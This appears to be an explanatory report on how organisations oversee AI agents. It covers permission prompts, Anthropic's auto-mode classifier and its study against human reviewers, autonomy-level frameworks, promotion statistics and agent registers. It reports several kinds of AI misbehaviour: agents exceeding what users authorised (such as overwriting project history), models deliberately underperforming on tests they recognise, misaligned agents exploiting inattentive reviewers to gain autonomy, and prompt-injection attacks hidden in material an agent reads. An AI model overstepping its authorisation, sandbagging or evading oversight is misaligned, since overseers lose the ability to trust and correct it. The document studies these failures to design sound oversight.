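Human reviewers usually see an agent's own explanation of the action they are asked to approve. CodeBuddy, a coding agent made by the Chinese technology company Tencent, presents complex commands with a plain-language explanation of what they will do. This helps a reviewer who cannot read the command, but if the agent has misunderstood its task, its explanation may repeat the mistake. An insurer could reduce this risk by having ordinary software add the amount, the account and the original claim form to the approval request, and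 by showing the agent's reasoning separately.

Auto mode also checks handoffs between agents. A sub-agent receives the coordinating agent's instructions where a user's message would normally be, so whatever the coordinator asks looks authorised. The classifier therefore checks each task when it is delegated, while it can still compare the task with the user's own request, and can block it. When the sub-agent finishes, the classifier reviews everything it did and attaches a warning if something looks wrong. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, a person takes over.

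Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions from its own employees' sessions, and it wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent. It also missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which Claude had exceeded what the user had authorised. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For example, it treated a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic concludes that auto mode is not a substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

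### People and the classifier compared

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code for most individual and team users, and in October it announced the same for most of its other Claude apps. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the evidence for the change. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, but the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

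The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6 per cent), while the classifier blocked 937 (89 per cent). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and that the testers blocked only six that the classifier allowed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
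| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using both people and the classifier would have made almost no difference compared with using the classifier alone. Together they would have blocked 943 commands, only six more than the classifier did by itself.

Testers blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate did not change. This fits the fatigue explanation. But Anthropic does not say whether the dangerous prompt appeared at a random point in the session, and testers who got through more than 50 prompts may have been quicker and less careful from the start. Fatigue also cannot be the whole explanation, because even fresh testers missed about five dangerous commands in six.

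The testers in the study had nothing at stake, and defenders of human approval consider stakes essential. They were not working on their own projects, and nothing would have happened to them or anyone else if a command had run. A claims director who must explain a wrong payment to a regulator has much more reason to check. The dangers were also obvious and of the kind that Anthropic designed the classifier to block, so we can learn little from the study about subtle errors, where a person's knowledge of a customer or business might give them an advantage over the classifier.

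Anthropic's data from real use avoid some of these problems. Users approved 97 per cent of single permission prompts. That figure alone does not prove carelessness, since most of the actions were probably safe and a perfect reviewer would have approved them too. Users' settings were more telling, and showed that many users were avoiding manual review. By June 2026 nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some shell commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks off.

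The company also looked at sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A language model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Anthropic found a gap at every level of severity it tested.

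These were real projects with real consequences, but users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing safer work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode than under manual approval, the auto mode figure would fall without any improvement in safety. The grading model may also have made mistakes, and Anthropic was assessing a product it sells.

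Anthropic commissioned two outside firms to test auto mode as well. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, with malicious instructions hidden in material the agent would read, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Without auto mode, only 0.09 per cent succeeded on average, so the models' own resistance explains most of that result. Neither firm tested how well people review.

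The evidence is fairly strong that a classifier catches more obvious dangers than developers who click through dozens of prompts, but it gives an insurer little reason to replace a manager who considers ten difficult claims a day with a classifier. A classifier also cannot be held accountable for what it allows. Administrators can switch auto mode off for a whole organisation or add actions that it must never permit, so someone at a company that uses it is still responsible for choosing those settings.

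### Asking people fewer questions

Defenders of human approval can accept most of this and still argue that organisations are asking people the wrong questions. Claude Code users rejected only 3 per cent of single permission requests but 39 per cent of the plans Claude presented. A reviewer can compare a plan's purpose with her own, while a single command halfway through a job may mean little to her. The figures do not prove that people notice danger in plans, since a user may reject a safe plan because she wants a different design, but they do show that people are still willing to say no when they have something worth considering.

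After a storm, the insurer might show its reviewer a single plan to pay 312 food claims in four suburbs, with the total cost and a chart of incident dates. If 40 of the claims are dated after the power came back, she can see a mistake in the chart that she would not see in any single claim. She then approves the batch, removes the 40 or changes the rule. The gateway must still ensure the agents pay only what she approved.

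Organisations can also sort actions by risk. Dayos, a Singapore-based automation company, did this for the agent that handles its internal IT requests. The company scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60 per cent of requests, including password resets, go through without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30 per cent, the agent diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, but an engineer must approve it. The agent does not work on the remaining 10 per cent, which include security changes.

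This leaves engineers with far fewer decisions, but it relies on the agent sorting requests correctly. Dayos counts access requests as fully reversible. An engineer can withdraw access granted to the wrong person, but that person may already have read information they shouldn't have seen. The agent also judges each ticket's urgency and complexity from its text, so it might group a badly described security change with password resets. It would be safer to tie the approval rule to the action, so that any change of permissions needs an engineer's approval however the agent classified the request. Dayos reports savings on software licences but no error rates.

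Technical limits can further reduce the number of approval requests. GovTech, the agency that builds Singapore's digital government services, lets developers run coding agents in closed environments called sandboxes. Some commands no longer need approval there.

Some requests will remain, and an organisation can cap how many each reviewer receives. Suppose a storm produces 600 claims that need a person's decision, at four minutes each. That is 40 hours of work. Two reviewers who can each concentrate for five hours a day will get through 150 claims a day and clear the queue in four days. The insurer can hire more reviewers, raise the threshold openly and accept the extra risk, or make customers wait. Without a cap, it is likely to approve claims that nobody has read. But a cap does not prevent automation bias. The Anthropic testers who missed most of the dangerous commands early on would have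 been well within any reasonable limit.

### Testing reviewers and giving them power

An organisation needs to know whether its reviewers are still checking the agents' work. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers override the agents and how quickly they respond. A reviewer who approves a file with six attachments in four seconds has not read it. Override rates are harder to interpret because they depend on how often the agent is wrong. Overriding 1 per cent of the assessment agent's recommendations could mean a reviewer catches every error if the agent is wrong about one claim in a hundred, but if it is wrong about ten in a hundred, the reviewer is missing at least nine errors in ten.

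Planting known errors removes this ambiguity, and Anthropic's study did essentially that. The insurer could mix 20 false claims into a month's work, with the gateway set to refuse payment on them whatever the reviewer decides. A reviewer who stops 14 has caught 70 per cent. Twenty cases are too few to judge one person, since her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48 to 85 per cent, but results from a whole team over several months would show whether the checkpoint works. The planted errors have to resemble the mistakes the agents make, because reviewers who see only crude forgeries will learn to spot only those. Employees should also know about the practice, or they may take it as a trap.

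If the tests go badly, the insurer should first look at what it asks of its reviewers. They may lack the knowledge to make the right decision, which is why IMDA wants overseers to have domain expertise and training in how agents commonly fail. They may also lack time, or a manager may judge them by how many files they clear. If reviewers lose their bonus when the queue grows, they have a strong reason to approve.

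She also needs the authority to act on what she finds. If she notices that the triage agent is misreading dates, rejecting one claim does nothing for the hundreds behind it. She should be able to pause the pipeline without first persuading the team that built it, and to reopen claims it has already decided. The insurer could also hold each automatic payment for a day before releasing it to the bank, much as Railway now delays deletions. It could then reverse a mistaken payment during that day, and fewer payments would need approval in advance, but customers who have just lost the contents of their fridge would wait longer for their money.

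## Widening autonomy as a track record builds up

Supporters of earned autonomy want organisations to treat AI agents much as an insurer treats a new claims handler. A supervisor usually reads all her files at first and only a sample after a few months. Later, she may settle claims alone up to a certain amount. The insurer lets her do more as it learns how well she works, without listing everything she might do or planning to check her work forever.

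This policy makes good use of reviewers' limited attention. A reviewer who has watched the payment agent settle thousands of small food claims correctly learns little from the next one, and could instead be checking flood claims, where the agent has hardly any record. The policy also limits the damage from early mistakes, because the agent has the least authority when the insurer knows the least about it. The insurer can set the agent's autonomy separately from its capability and change it later, so it doesn't have to choose between banning a capable agent and giving it full autonomy.

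Hospitals have long trained people this way. *Generative Language Models in Medical Education* describes how students first observe, then work under direct supervision, then under looser supervision, and finally practise alone. A student who can take a patient's history unsupervised in one clinic may need close supervision in another. There can be many steps in this progression. A Taiwanese scale for radiation technologists, described in *Development, implementation, and evaluation of entrustable professional activities*, divides indirect supervision alone into three grades: the supervisor checks every item, then only the key items, then those only if needed.

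### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy by the role left to the user. In its running example, a user asks an agent how generative AI has affected the US economy. The model, tools and computer are the same at every level, and only the user's role changes.

At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the work while the agent helps on request, for instance by summarising a paper. At level 2 she is a collaborator, who divides the tasks with the agent, edits its work directly and can take over at any time. At level 3 she is a consultant. The agent does the planning, and she comments on its plan and findings but may have no way to take control. At level 4 she is an approver, and the agent contacts her only when it gets stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential. At level 5 she is an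 observer, who can read the logs and press an emergency off switch while the agent produces the whole report.

The user in this scheme may be another agent. If the insurer's coordinator agent approves the payment agent's requests, the payment agent is at level 4 even though no person is involved. An insurer that reports "all payments require approval" should say whether a person or an agent approves them. The mix of levels matters too. In a system of only level 1 agents, every agent waits for instructions, while Feng and colleagues expect a system of level 5 agents to be difficult to steer, debug and audit.

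They suggest finding an agent's level by running it on a set of tasks without help, then adding approvals, advice and closer collaboration until it succeeds often enough. The level reflects the least help it needs. They also propose that an outside body certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. The certificate would cover one combination of model, prompts, tools and environment, and the developer would have to renew it if any of these changed.

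### ExxonMobil's two scales

The oil company ExxonMobil separates autonomy from capability in its approval process. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, July 2026) describes one scale for what the company allows an agent to do and another for what the agent is able to do.

| Level | Allowed autonomy (A) | Capability (C) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person calls the agent for each small task and corrects its errors ("hands on") | Recognises patterns or does simple reasoning when called |
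| 2 | The agent advises and people act ("instructions on") | Reasons well enough to help people decide |
| 3 | The agent carries out a workflow under supervision ("eyes on") | Plans and uses tools to finish a task that people define |
| 4 | People set goals and limits but do not approve each step ("mind on") | Plans and finishes open-ended work from a goal |
| 5 | People set policies and the agent makes decisions within them ("mind off") | Monitors, adapts and runs a whole operation |

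The kind of failure changes as an agent is allowed more autonomy. At A2 the agent can give bad advice, and at A3 it can take an unwanted action. At A4 nobody supervises the steps, so failures mostly come from badly chosen goals or limits. At A5 they come from gaps in the organisation's policies and accountability. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay between A1 and A3.

Assessors first rate the capability of the whole system, which caps its autonomy, so a system at C4 can have at most A4. They then ask whether the risk is acceptable, using the company's existing risk questionnaires and considering the possible impact, whether anyone could reverse the actions, and who would be accountable. If the risk is too high, they consider a lower level. If the risk is still too high at A1, the company should redesign the application before deploying it.

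A ceiling on autonomy that rises only with capability may be too strict for simple software. Feng and colleagues describe an agent whose only tool is a calculator, which can do large numbers of sums in the background without supervision. It has little capability and a great deal of autonomy, and seems harmless. Zheng and colleagues themselves say that a less capable system may have more freedom within a tight scope, which is hard to reconcile with such a ceiling.

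Their main example is a multi-agent system that repairs gaps in ExxonMobil's drilling sensor data. When a user asks it to "find and fix data gaps", a supervisor agent calls one sub-agent to find the gaps, another to work out the cause from the logs, and a third to start a repair job. Each sub-agent rates only C3, but the system as a whole rates C4 because it breaks a goal into tasks and coordinates the work. Rating only the individual sub-agents would have understated what the system could do.

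ExxonMobil runs this system at A3, one level below its ceiling. An unsupervised repair could corrupt downstream data, lower data quality without anyone noticing, or waste computing power, so a person monitors the results and approves consequential actions. Zheng and colleagues consider A3 safe enough because people can check the output against independent data and undo the repairs, and because each sub-agent reasons for only three or four steps. The company also limits how often the agents can loop and keeps audit records that nobody can alter.

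Their argument relies heavily on reversibility, but an engineer can undo a repair only after noticing that it went wrong. The silent errors they fear are the most likely to stay in the data, so checking repairs against independent data probably protects the company more than the ability to undo them.

A second system answers questions from engineers who review about 20,000 oil field reports a year. ExxonMobil rates it C3 but allows only A2, so it gives advice and people do the rest. Nobody can independently verify its conclusions, and equipment of the wrong size is hard to replace once it is down a well.

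The company can move the data system down to A2, or back up to A3, without reassessing its capability. The conditions for moving up are qualitative, such as growing confidence and better ways to reverse mistakes.

### Approval does not make an action reversible

At A3, an agent's action must have a person's approval, be reversible, or come with some other way to limit the damage. This treats approval and reversibility as alternatives, although approval makes a mistake less likely while reversibility limits the harm it does.

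Safin and Balta's *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (May 2026) rates autonomy and agency on separate five-level scales. The autonomy scale is adapted from Feng and colleagues. The agency scale covers what a system can perceive and affect. An agent at the lowest level only reasons about text that someone gives it. The next levels add safe local tools, then read-only access to outside sources, then changes that are easy to undo, such as drafts. The top level covers changes that are hard to undo, including final submissions and payments.

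A payment is at the top level whether the agent sends it alone or a claims manager approves it first, because reversibility depends on the action, not on who authorised it. To make payments easier to reverse, the insurer has to change how they work, for example by adding a one-day hold so that the agent creates only a pending payment. Safin and Balta call this write staging.

The two scales constrain each other. When an agent has more autonomy, people have fewer chances to correct its errors, so it should have less power to do damage. An agent that scans new legislation all day and posts summaries can run with almost no supervision because it cannot change any official record, but one that files contracts needs a person involved at the important steps. Safin and Balta offer this as a qualitative guide, with no formula for the trade-off.

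In one of their examples, a public body did widen its agents' autonomy as performance improved. The agents sorted incoming documents and emailed each one to the responsible department. At first, an expert approved every email. As the sorting became more accurate, the expected number of misdirected documents fell below the threshold that justified checking everything, and the body dropped the checkpoint. An expert now sees only the documents that the system has low confidence in sorting.

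Safin and Balta count these emails as reversible, since recipients can notice and correct a mistake. Singapore's framework treats sent messages as irreversible, which is more fitting for a medical report sent to the wrong person than for a receipt.

### How many clean runs a promotion needs

None of these scales tells the insurer when to promote an agent. Suppose a manager approves every payment today, and the insurer wants the payment agent to settle food claims of up to 500 dollars alone. It decides that it can accept one wrong payment in 1,000. If the agent failed exactly that often, and its failures were independent, the chance of N correct payments in a row would be 0.999^N. The insurer wants a run so long that such an agent would complete it at most 5 per cent of the time:

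0.999^N ≤ 0.05, so N ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

After 2,995 independent payments without a failure, an organisation can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the same number for safety tests of AI models. The table shows how long an insurer with 40 food claims each working day would take to meet different standards.

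| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Time at 40 claims a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | Under a day |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 8 working days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 15 weeks |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | Almost 3 years |

Organisations may be tempted to settle for far less evidence. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), a paper from Pheo, which sells software that controls agents' actions, acknowledges that the company chose its threshold of ten clean approvals without deriving it. Ten clean runs are too few to rule out a failure rate as high as 25.9 per cent, though this doesn't mean that the next action has a one-in-four chance of failing.

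If the agent fails once during the test, the insurer would need about 4,740 runs in total to reach the same confidence, and if it fails twice, about 6,300. Even an agent that errs on average once in 2,000 payments, half the rate the insurer allows, has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 2,995 without a mistake.

Pheo's software resets the count to zero after each rejection. This rule is less strict than it sounds, because any agent that sometimes succeeds will eventually have a long enough lucky run if the insurer keeps counting. By the paper's formula, an agent with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 payments would reach the required 2,995 clean runs in a row after about 19,000 payments on average. The insurer should therefore decide before it starts how many payments it will count and how many failures it will accept.

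Over 10,000 payments a year, an agent that only just met the 1 in 1,000 standard would make about ten wrong ones. With a cap of 500 dollars each, they would cost at most 5,000 dollars, which an insurer can easily bear. The insurer could not accept the same failure rate for releasing medical records. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 clean runs, more than many organisations will ever have. Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In 1993, *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* warned that the reliability required of critical software was often near or beyond the limits of the state of the art.

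### When past runs stop counting

The calculation assumes that future payments will resemble past ones, but promotion itself can change them. Once fraudsters learn that nobody reads claims under 500 dollars, they will probably send more of them. Kaur points out that a clean result on one set of inputs puts no limit on the failure rate for a different set, unless there is reason to think the two are alike. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) therefore recommends promoting an agent for one class of action at a time. Hundreds of clean restarts of an online service, for example, do not show whether an agent can safely replace the service's passwords.

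A new model raises the same doubt about every task, because the record covers only a particular model with particular prompts and tools. If the vendor replaces the model in week 14, the insurer may have to start its 15-week count again. Keeping the old model for longer would help, but vendors eventually withdraw old models, and the new one may well be better. A sensible compromise is to run the new model on claims the insurer has already settled before deciding how much of the old record still applies.

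Failures are also often linked. If the triage agent misreads the date format on one city's forms, it may get every claim from that city wrong, so a hundred similar claims provide much less evidence than a hundred unrelated ones. Kaur uses a standard correction, where m is the number of cases in each group and ρ is how strongly results within a group are correlated:

effective number of runs = actual number ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

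Suppose the insurer's 3,000 clean claims came from 30 storms, with 100 claims each, and ρ is 0.1. The effective number is 3,000 ÷ 10.9, or about 275. That is enough to rule out a failure rate above roughly 1 in 90, but not one as low as 1 in 1,000. The correction is approximate, but it shows why the insurer should spread its test over many storms, regions and kinds of claim.

The most awkward problem is that reviewers miss mistakes. If a payment counts as clean whenever a reviewer approves it, the mistakes they miss count as clean too. The testers in Anthropic's study of permission prompts stopped only about 14 per cent of dangerous commands. If the insurer's reviewers did no better, an agent that seemed to fail once in 1,000 payments could be failing about once in 140. Corrections can also hide errors. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* gives the example of a reviewer who approves every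 database query, but only after fixing its time window or target. The approval rate is 100 per cent, yet the agent would repeat the error every time if it worked alone.

*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* acknowledges that approvals by themselves measure only how often an agent fails under review, while the operator needs to know how often it would fail without review. The paper offers no way to derive the second rate from the first.

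### From a sandbox to real payments

An insurer can get closer to that second figure by testing the agents before anyone relies on them. Reid and colleagues recommend starting in a sandbox with few agents and few permitted actions, then adding complexity as trust in the controls grows. The tests should cover the whole system and include deliberate faults, such as a sub-agent that stops responding, a corrupted handoff or two tools that contradict each other. The testers then see whether the system contains the fault or makes it worse.

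The insurer could begin with 3,000 food claims it settled last year. The agents could work through them in a few hours, and no customer would be at risk. Careful staff would need to recheck a good sample of the original decisions, since an agent that repeats an old mistake is still wrong.

The next stage would be what *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) calls shadow mode, in which the system records an agent's output but does not deliver it. Claims handlers decide new claims without seeing the agents' answers, and the insurer compares their decisions with the agents'. This deals with much of the reviewer problem, because handlers cannot simply accept an answer they haven't seen. In trial mode, a person reviews each of the agents' decisions before it takes effect, while in production mode people review only some of them.

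Even then, the insurer can raise the agent's limit gradually, letting it pay up to 50 dollars on its own, then 200, then 500. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) includes staged value limits like these among the conditions an organisation might set for promotion.

At each stage the evidence may be too thin to decide either way. *AgentAssay* (2026) proposes that tests of agents have a third verdict, "inconclusive", besides pass and fail. In its example, an agent must succeed at least 85 per cent of the time. After 50 trials its true rate could still plausibly be as low as 78.9 per cent, so it has not yet passed. Without the third verdict, a manager under pressure to launch might read "has not failed" as "has passed".

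### Taking autonomy away again

Most of these schemes make demotion easier than promotion. Under *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI, an agent must complete at least three work cycles without a critical error for its first promotion, five for its second and eight for its third. Any team member can demote the agent without formal approval. A critical error or a shortage of people to check the agent's work triggers immediate demotion.

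*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026), another proposal from Pheo, sets a separate level of autonomy for each of an agent's skills. An agent moves up a level only if people correct its work rarely and less often than before, and a named person authorises the change. The system demotes it automatically if the correction rate rises too far. Because a low rate may only mean that reviewers have stopped looking, Weber and Taneja too recommend planting known errors. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for coding agents, would also demote an agent automatically if it did worse in tests after a model upgrade.

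It would be better to demote an agent at once for a serious error, such as paying a stranger, but to react to small errors only if they become more frequent than the standard allows. An agent that exactly meets the 1-in-1,000 standard and handles 40 claims a day will make a mistake about every five weeks. If each mistake sent it back to earn another 2,995 clean runs, which takes at least 15 weeks, it would spend most of its time under review despite meeting the standard the insurer had agreed to.

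Demotion must also cover every copy of the agent. If the insurer lowers the payment agent's limit but the coordinator can start a new copy with the old limit, the demotion has no effect.

Some actions should never become autonomous. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* includes deleting a repository and using secret credentials among these, because such actions remain irrecoverable however clean an agent's record is. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) would let agents hold standing permissions for routine, reversible, low-stakes work, though an organisation could still withdraw them automatically.

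### How an agent differs from an apprentice

Reid and colleagues suggest that an organisation might evaluate an agent more like an apprentice, gathering evidence over time instead of relying on one initial assessment. They add that the comparison is incomplete, because nobody can sanction an AI or hold it accountable. A careless apprentice may lose her job and her reputation. Her good record is therefore evidence of her motives as well as her skill, and those motives will remain when her work changes.

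*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) proposes giving agents something to lose. Each agent would have a budget for its work, a bonus for verified results and a reserve that it receives only if it stays in service long enough. Its authority would rise over several review cycles and fall automatically after a verified incident. The budget would limit an agent's spending whether or not the agent responded to incentives. It is much less clear that a bonus would make a language model take more care over a claim, and an insurer should not rely on that.

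But punishment has more than one purpose. Dismissing a dishonest cashier deters other cashiers and also keeps this one away from the till. Demoting an agent similarly limits the harm it can do, even if it has no deterrent effect. The people who promoted the agent can still face consequences, which is a good reason to require a named person to authorise promotions. This answers the objection fairly well for small payments, where the insurer can compensate the customer and lower the limit, but less well where no compensation would be adequate.

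An agent's mistakes also spread further than an apprentice's. An apprentice who misreads dates gets only her own few files wrong, but if the triage agent has the same flaw, all fifty copies of it will misread the dates in every file. Fifty copies build up a track record fifty times faster than one, but much of that evidence is redundant because they share the same weaknesses.

Rare and new situations are a more serious problem. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* acknowledges that some dangerous failures are so rare that an organisation will never collect enough runs to justify promotion, even if every run has been clean. A thousand claims for spoiled food would not show how the assessment agent would handle a claim for insulin. A new employee would probably notice that the insulin claim was different and ask someone.

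The insurer can reply that it needs the record only for ordinary claims. Software outside the model could refer a claim to a person if it had an unusual item, a new bank account or a high amount, and the spending cap would limit losses from any it missed. This works well where ordinary claims are common and their features are easy to list. It helps little with an agent that investigates complaints, because most of its cases are unusual.

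An agent may also behave differently when people are checking it. Kaur notes that models can deliberately underperform in tests they recognise, and Feng and colleagues ask how to stop a misaligned agent from exploiting inattentive users to gain more autonomy. A clean record earned under supervision would then not reliably show what the agent does alone. Random audits after promotion would help, provided nothing in the claim reveals which payments someone will check. The insurer would have to continue these audits for as long as the agent worked alone, and retain enough skilled claims handlers to do them.

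## Roles, shared rules and identity, within and between organisations

Most accounts departments pay the right suppliers the right amounts, although their clerks make mistakes and a few are dishonest. One clerk enters an invoice, another approves it, and someone outside the department later compares the ledger with the bank statement. Because an error or theft must get past several people with different jobs, and leaves a record for an auditor to follow, the company gets a dependable result without knowing which clerks are careful.

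Supporters of shared roles and rules would organise AI agents much as organisations already organise people. An insurer could then use a claims-assessment agent without predicting its next decision or waiting for thousands of error-free runs, because another part of the system would probably catch a bad decision and someone would be responsible for correcting it. The method also suits agents the insurer cannot inspect, such as a repair firm's, since companies have long used contracts and courts to deal with strangers. Reid and colleagues point out that organisations already know how to coordinate imperfect workers, and would extend separation of duties, audit trails and supplier checks to agents instead of starting afresh.

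### Norms and electronic institutions

Computer scientists were writing rules for groups of software agents long before language models. In a normative multi-agent system, the agents share norms, which are guides to conduct that make each agent easier for the others to predict. Designers often express norms in deontic logic, the logic of what someone must or may do. If O(x) means that an agent must do x, then prohibition and permission follow from it:

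prohibition of x = O(not x)

permission of x = not O(not x)

An agent may therefore do anything that no rule obliges it to avoid. In practice a norm also needs a condition, and a sanction for agents that break it. The insurer might write:

| Norm | Example | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | The assessment agent must decide a complete claim within one working day | The coordinator reassigns the claim and alerts the agent's owner |
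| Permission | The triage agent may ask a customer for one missing document | None, since an agent cannot break a permission |
| Prohibition | The payment agent must not pay a claim that nobody has approved | The payment gateway refuses, and a second attempt suspends the agent |

Designers can enforce a norm by making a breach impossible, as a spending cap does, or they can leave the breach possible, watch for it and respond. The second approach gives agents more discretion, which is sometimes useful. For example, an assessment agent that misses its deadline because a claim looks fraudulent has probably done the right thing. But the insurer must then detect breaches reliably, and any sanction must influence how agents behave.

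Electronic institutions mostly made it impossible for agents to break the rules. Researchers in Barcelona modelled an early one on a Spanish fish auction. It had roles, such as buyer and auctioneer, and a sequence of scenes, such as registration, bidding and settlement. In each scene, agents in a given role could send only certain messages. A buyer's agent could follow any bidding strategy its owner liked, but it could not bid before registering or leave without settling its debts. The agent communicated through the institution's own software, which passed on only the messages that the rules allowed at that moment, so the auction house never had to examine how the agent worked.

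The insurer's pipeline, with its fixed fields and payment gateway, works in much the same way. But the older agents had an advantage because their small formal vocabulary meant software could always distinguish a bid from a question. If a triage agent writes "please treat this as approved" in a notes field, a program can't easily classify that as a comment, a request or an approval.

### Separating duties

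Under separation of duties, no single actor can both start and approve a consequential action. In an accounts department, this works partly because different people do the two steps, so a clerk who wants to steal must persuade a colleague to risk her job.

Two agents that run on the same model don't have this independence, because whatever fools one may also fool the other. The insurer therefore gains little by splitting one agent into a requester and an approver that read the same text. The approver should take the facts from the insurer's own records, and it could be a different model, an ordinary program or a person.

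A coordinator can also undo the separation of duties. In the insurer's pipeline, the coordinator starts both the agent that recommends a payment and the agent that sends it, so a fraudster who controls the coordinator controls both steps. This is another reason to make the coordinator an ordinary program, and to have the gateway check an approval that the coordinator cannot write.

### A register of agents and an identity for each one

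A company needs a register of its agents because it can't assign roles to agents it has lost track of. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, lists what a financial firm might record about each system: its configuration, permitted actions, test dates and methods, unresolved findings, accountable owner and status.

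The register describes designs, but after a storm the insurer may be running fifty copies of its triage agent. Reid and colleagues recommend giving each running copy, or instance, its own identity so that investigators can separate the actions of otherwise identical agents. For example, "Triage 0317" might be the copy that handled one woman's claim on Tuesday morning. Its identity should link to the version of the design it ran, the agent that started it, the principal it served on that task and a named owner. The insurer must keep this record for as long as a customer can complain, even if the copy ran for only a few minutes.

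No owner can follow fifty copies of an agent at once, so she is responsible for the agent's design, its limits and the business process it carries out, much as a team leader is responsible for how her team works. If she leaves the company, someone must take over her entry in the register before her account closes.

Agents should also have their own accounts. When an agent borrows an employee's login, the records show only that her account deleted a file, and nobody can tell whether she or the agent did it. Reid and colleagues describe two other situations in which a company can identify the agent at fault but not a responsible person. An agent may serve many employees without recording whose request it was following, or the company may never have linked the agent to anyone. They consider all of these problems fixable with mature technology, particularly the identity and access management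 systems that companies already use for staff.

It is harder to make sure that the register is complete. Markovic (2026), in *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance*, reports on interviews that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, held with 154 executives at 128 organisations. Some organisations still put work that took days through reviews designed for six-month IT programmes. When a two-week experiment had to wait a month for approval, some teams stopped asking for it. An insurer can give teams a reason to register their agents by issuing credentials only to registered ones, so that an unregistered agent cannot open the claims database. However, an employee could still run an unregistered agent under her own login.

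### Approving, suspending and retiring agents

Someone must decide which agents enter the register and when they leave it. AIUC recommends an arrangement that banks and insurers already use for other risks. The team that wants the agent makes the case for it, a separate function challenges the tests and limits, and internal audit later examines whether the controls work. The firm makes the decision, even if it has hired an outside assessor.

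An approval covers a particular set of tasks, data, tools, counterparties and limits. If the insurer later gives the assessment agent a new model or a higher payment limit, the approving body should reassess whatever the change affects. It usually doesn't need to reassess the rest if the team can show that the change doesn't affect it.

An agent's status in the register should also control its access to systems. Suspending the triage agent should automatically withdraw the credentials of all its copies and their sub-agents. Otherwise, an agent listed as "retired" could still be reading the insurer's claims.

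Suspension should take minutes, and sorting projects by risk can make approval faster. Markovic describes how the Brazilian bank Bradesco asks whether a project involves personal data, whether it runs live or in batches, and whether a person must stay involved. Each combination of answers determines a risk level and a set of controls. Faster approval gives teams with low-risk projects less reason to hide them.

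### Tracing a wrong payment

Suppose a customer claims 180 dollars for spoiled food. She also attaches a 300-dollar bill for repairing her freezer, which her policy doesn't cover. The insurer pays her 480 dollars, and an auditor notices three weeks later. If each agent has an identity and the insurer has logged the whole chain, the auditor finds this:

| Time | Agent or software | What it received | What it did |
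|---|---|---|---|
| 09:02:11 | Triage 0317 | Claim form, food receipt, repair bill | Recorded "spoiled food, $480" |
| 09:02:40 | Assessment 0122 | Triage record, policy, weather record | Recommended paying $480 |
| 09:02:58 | Payment 0209 | Approved amount, account on file | Asked the gateway to send $480 |
| 09:02:59 | Payment gateway | Payment request, approval record | Sent $480 |

The auditor works backwards from the bank transfer. The gateway and the payment agent followed the approval. The assessment agent could not see the attachments, and it applied the policy correctly to an entry of 480 dollars for food. The triage agent had made the error by adding the repair bill to the cost of the food. If the auditor changes that entry to 180 dollars and reruns the later steps, the insurer pays the right amount.

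She can trace Triage 0317 to version 7 of the triage agent and to its owner, the head of claims intake. The owner can then search for every claim version 7 handled that included a repair bill. Identical copies tend to repeat a mistake, so other cases of it are much easier to find than they would be if human clerks had handled the claims.

Proposals differ on what to log. Reid and colleagues want to record each message and what each agent inferred from it, so that investigators can see where an invented fact began. AIUC argues for logging inputs, tool calls, permissions, approvals and results rather than the model's reasoning, because the reasoning a model displays may not reflect how it reached its answer. Reid and colleagues accept that such reasoning can be unfaithful, but consider it one of the best tools for understanding an agent's decisions. An auditor can use both kinds of record if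 she treats the agent's explanation as a lead to check rather than as proof, although in this case the inputs and outputs are enough.

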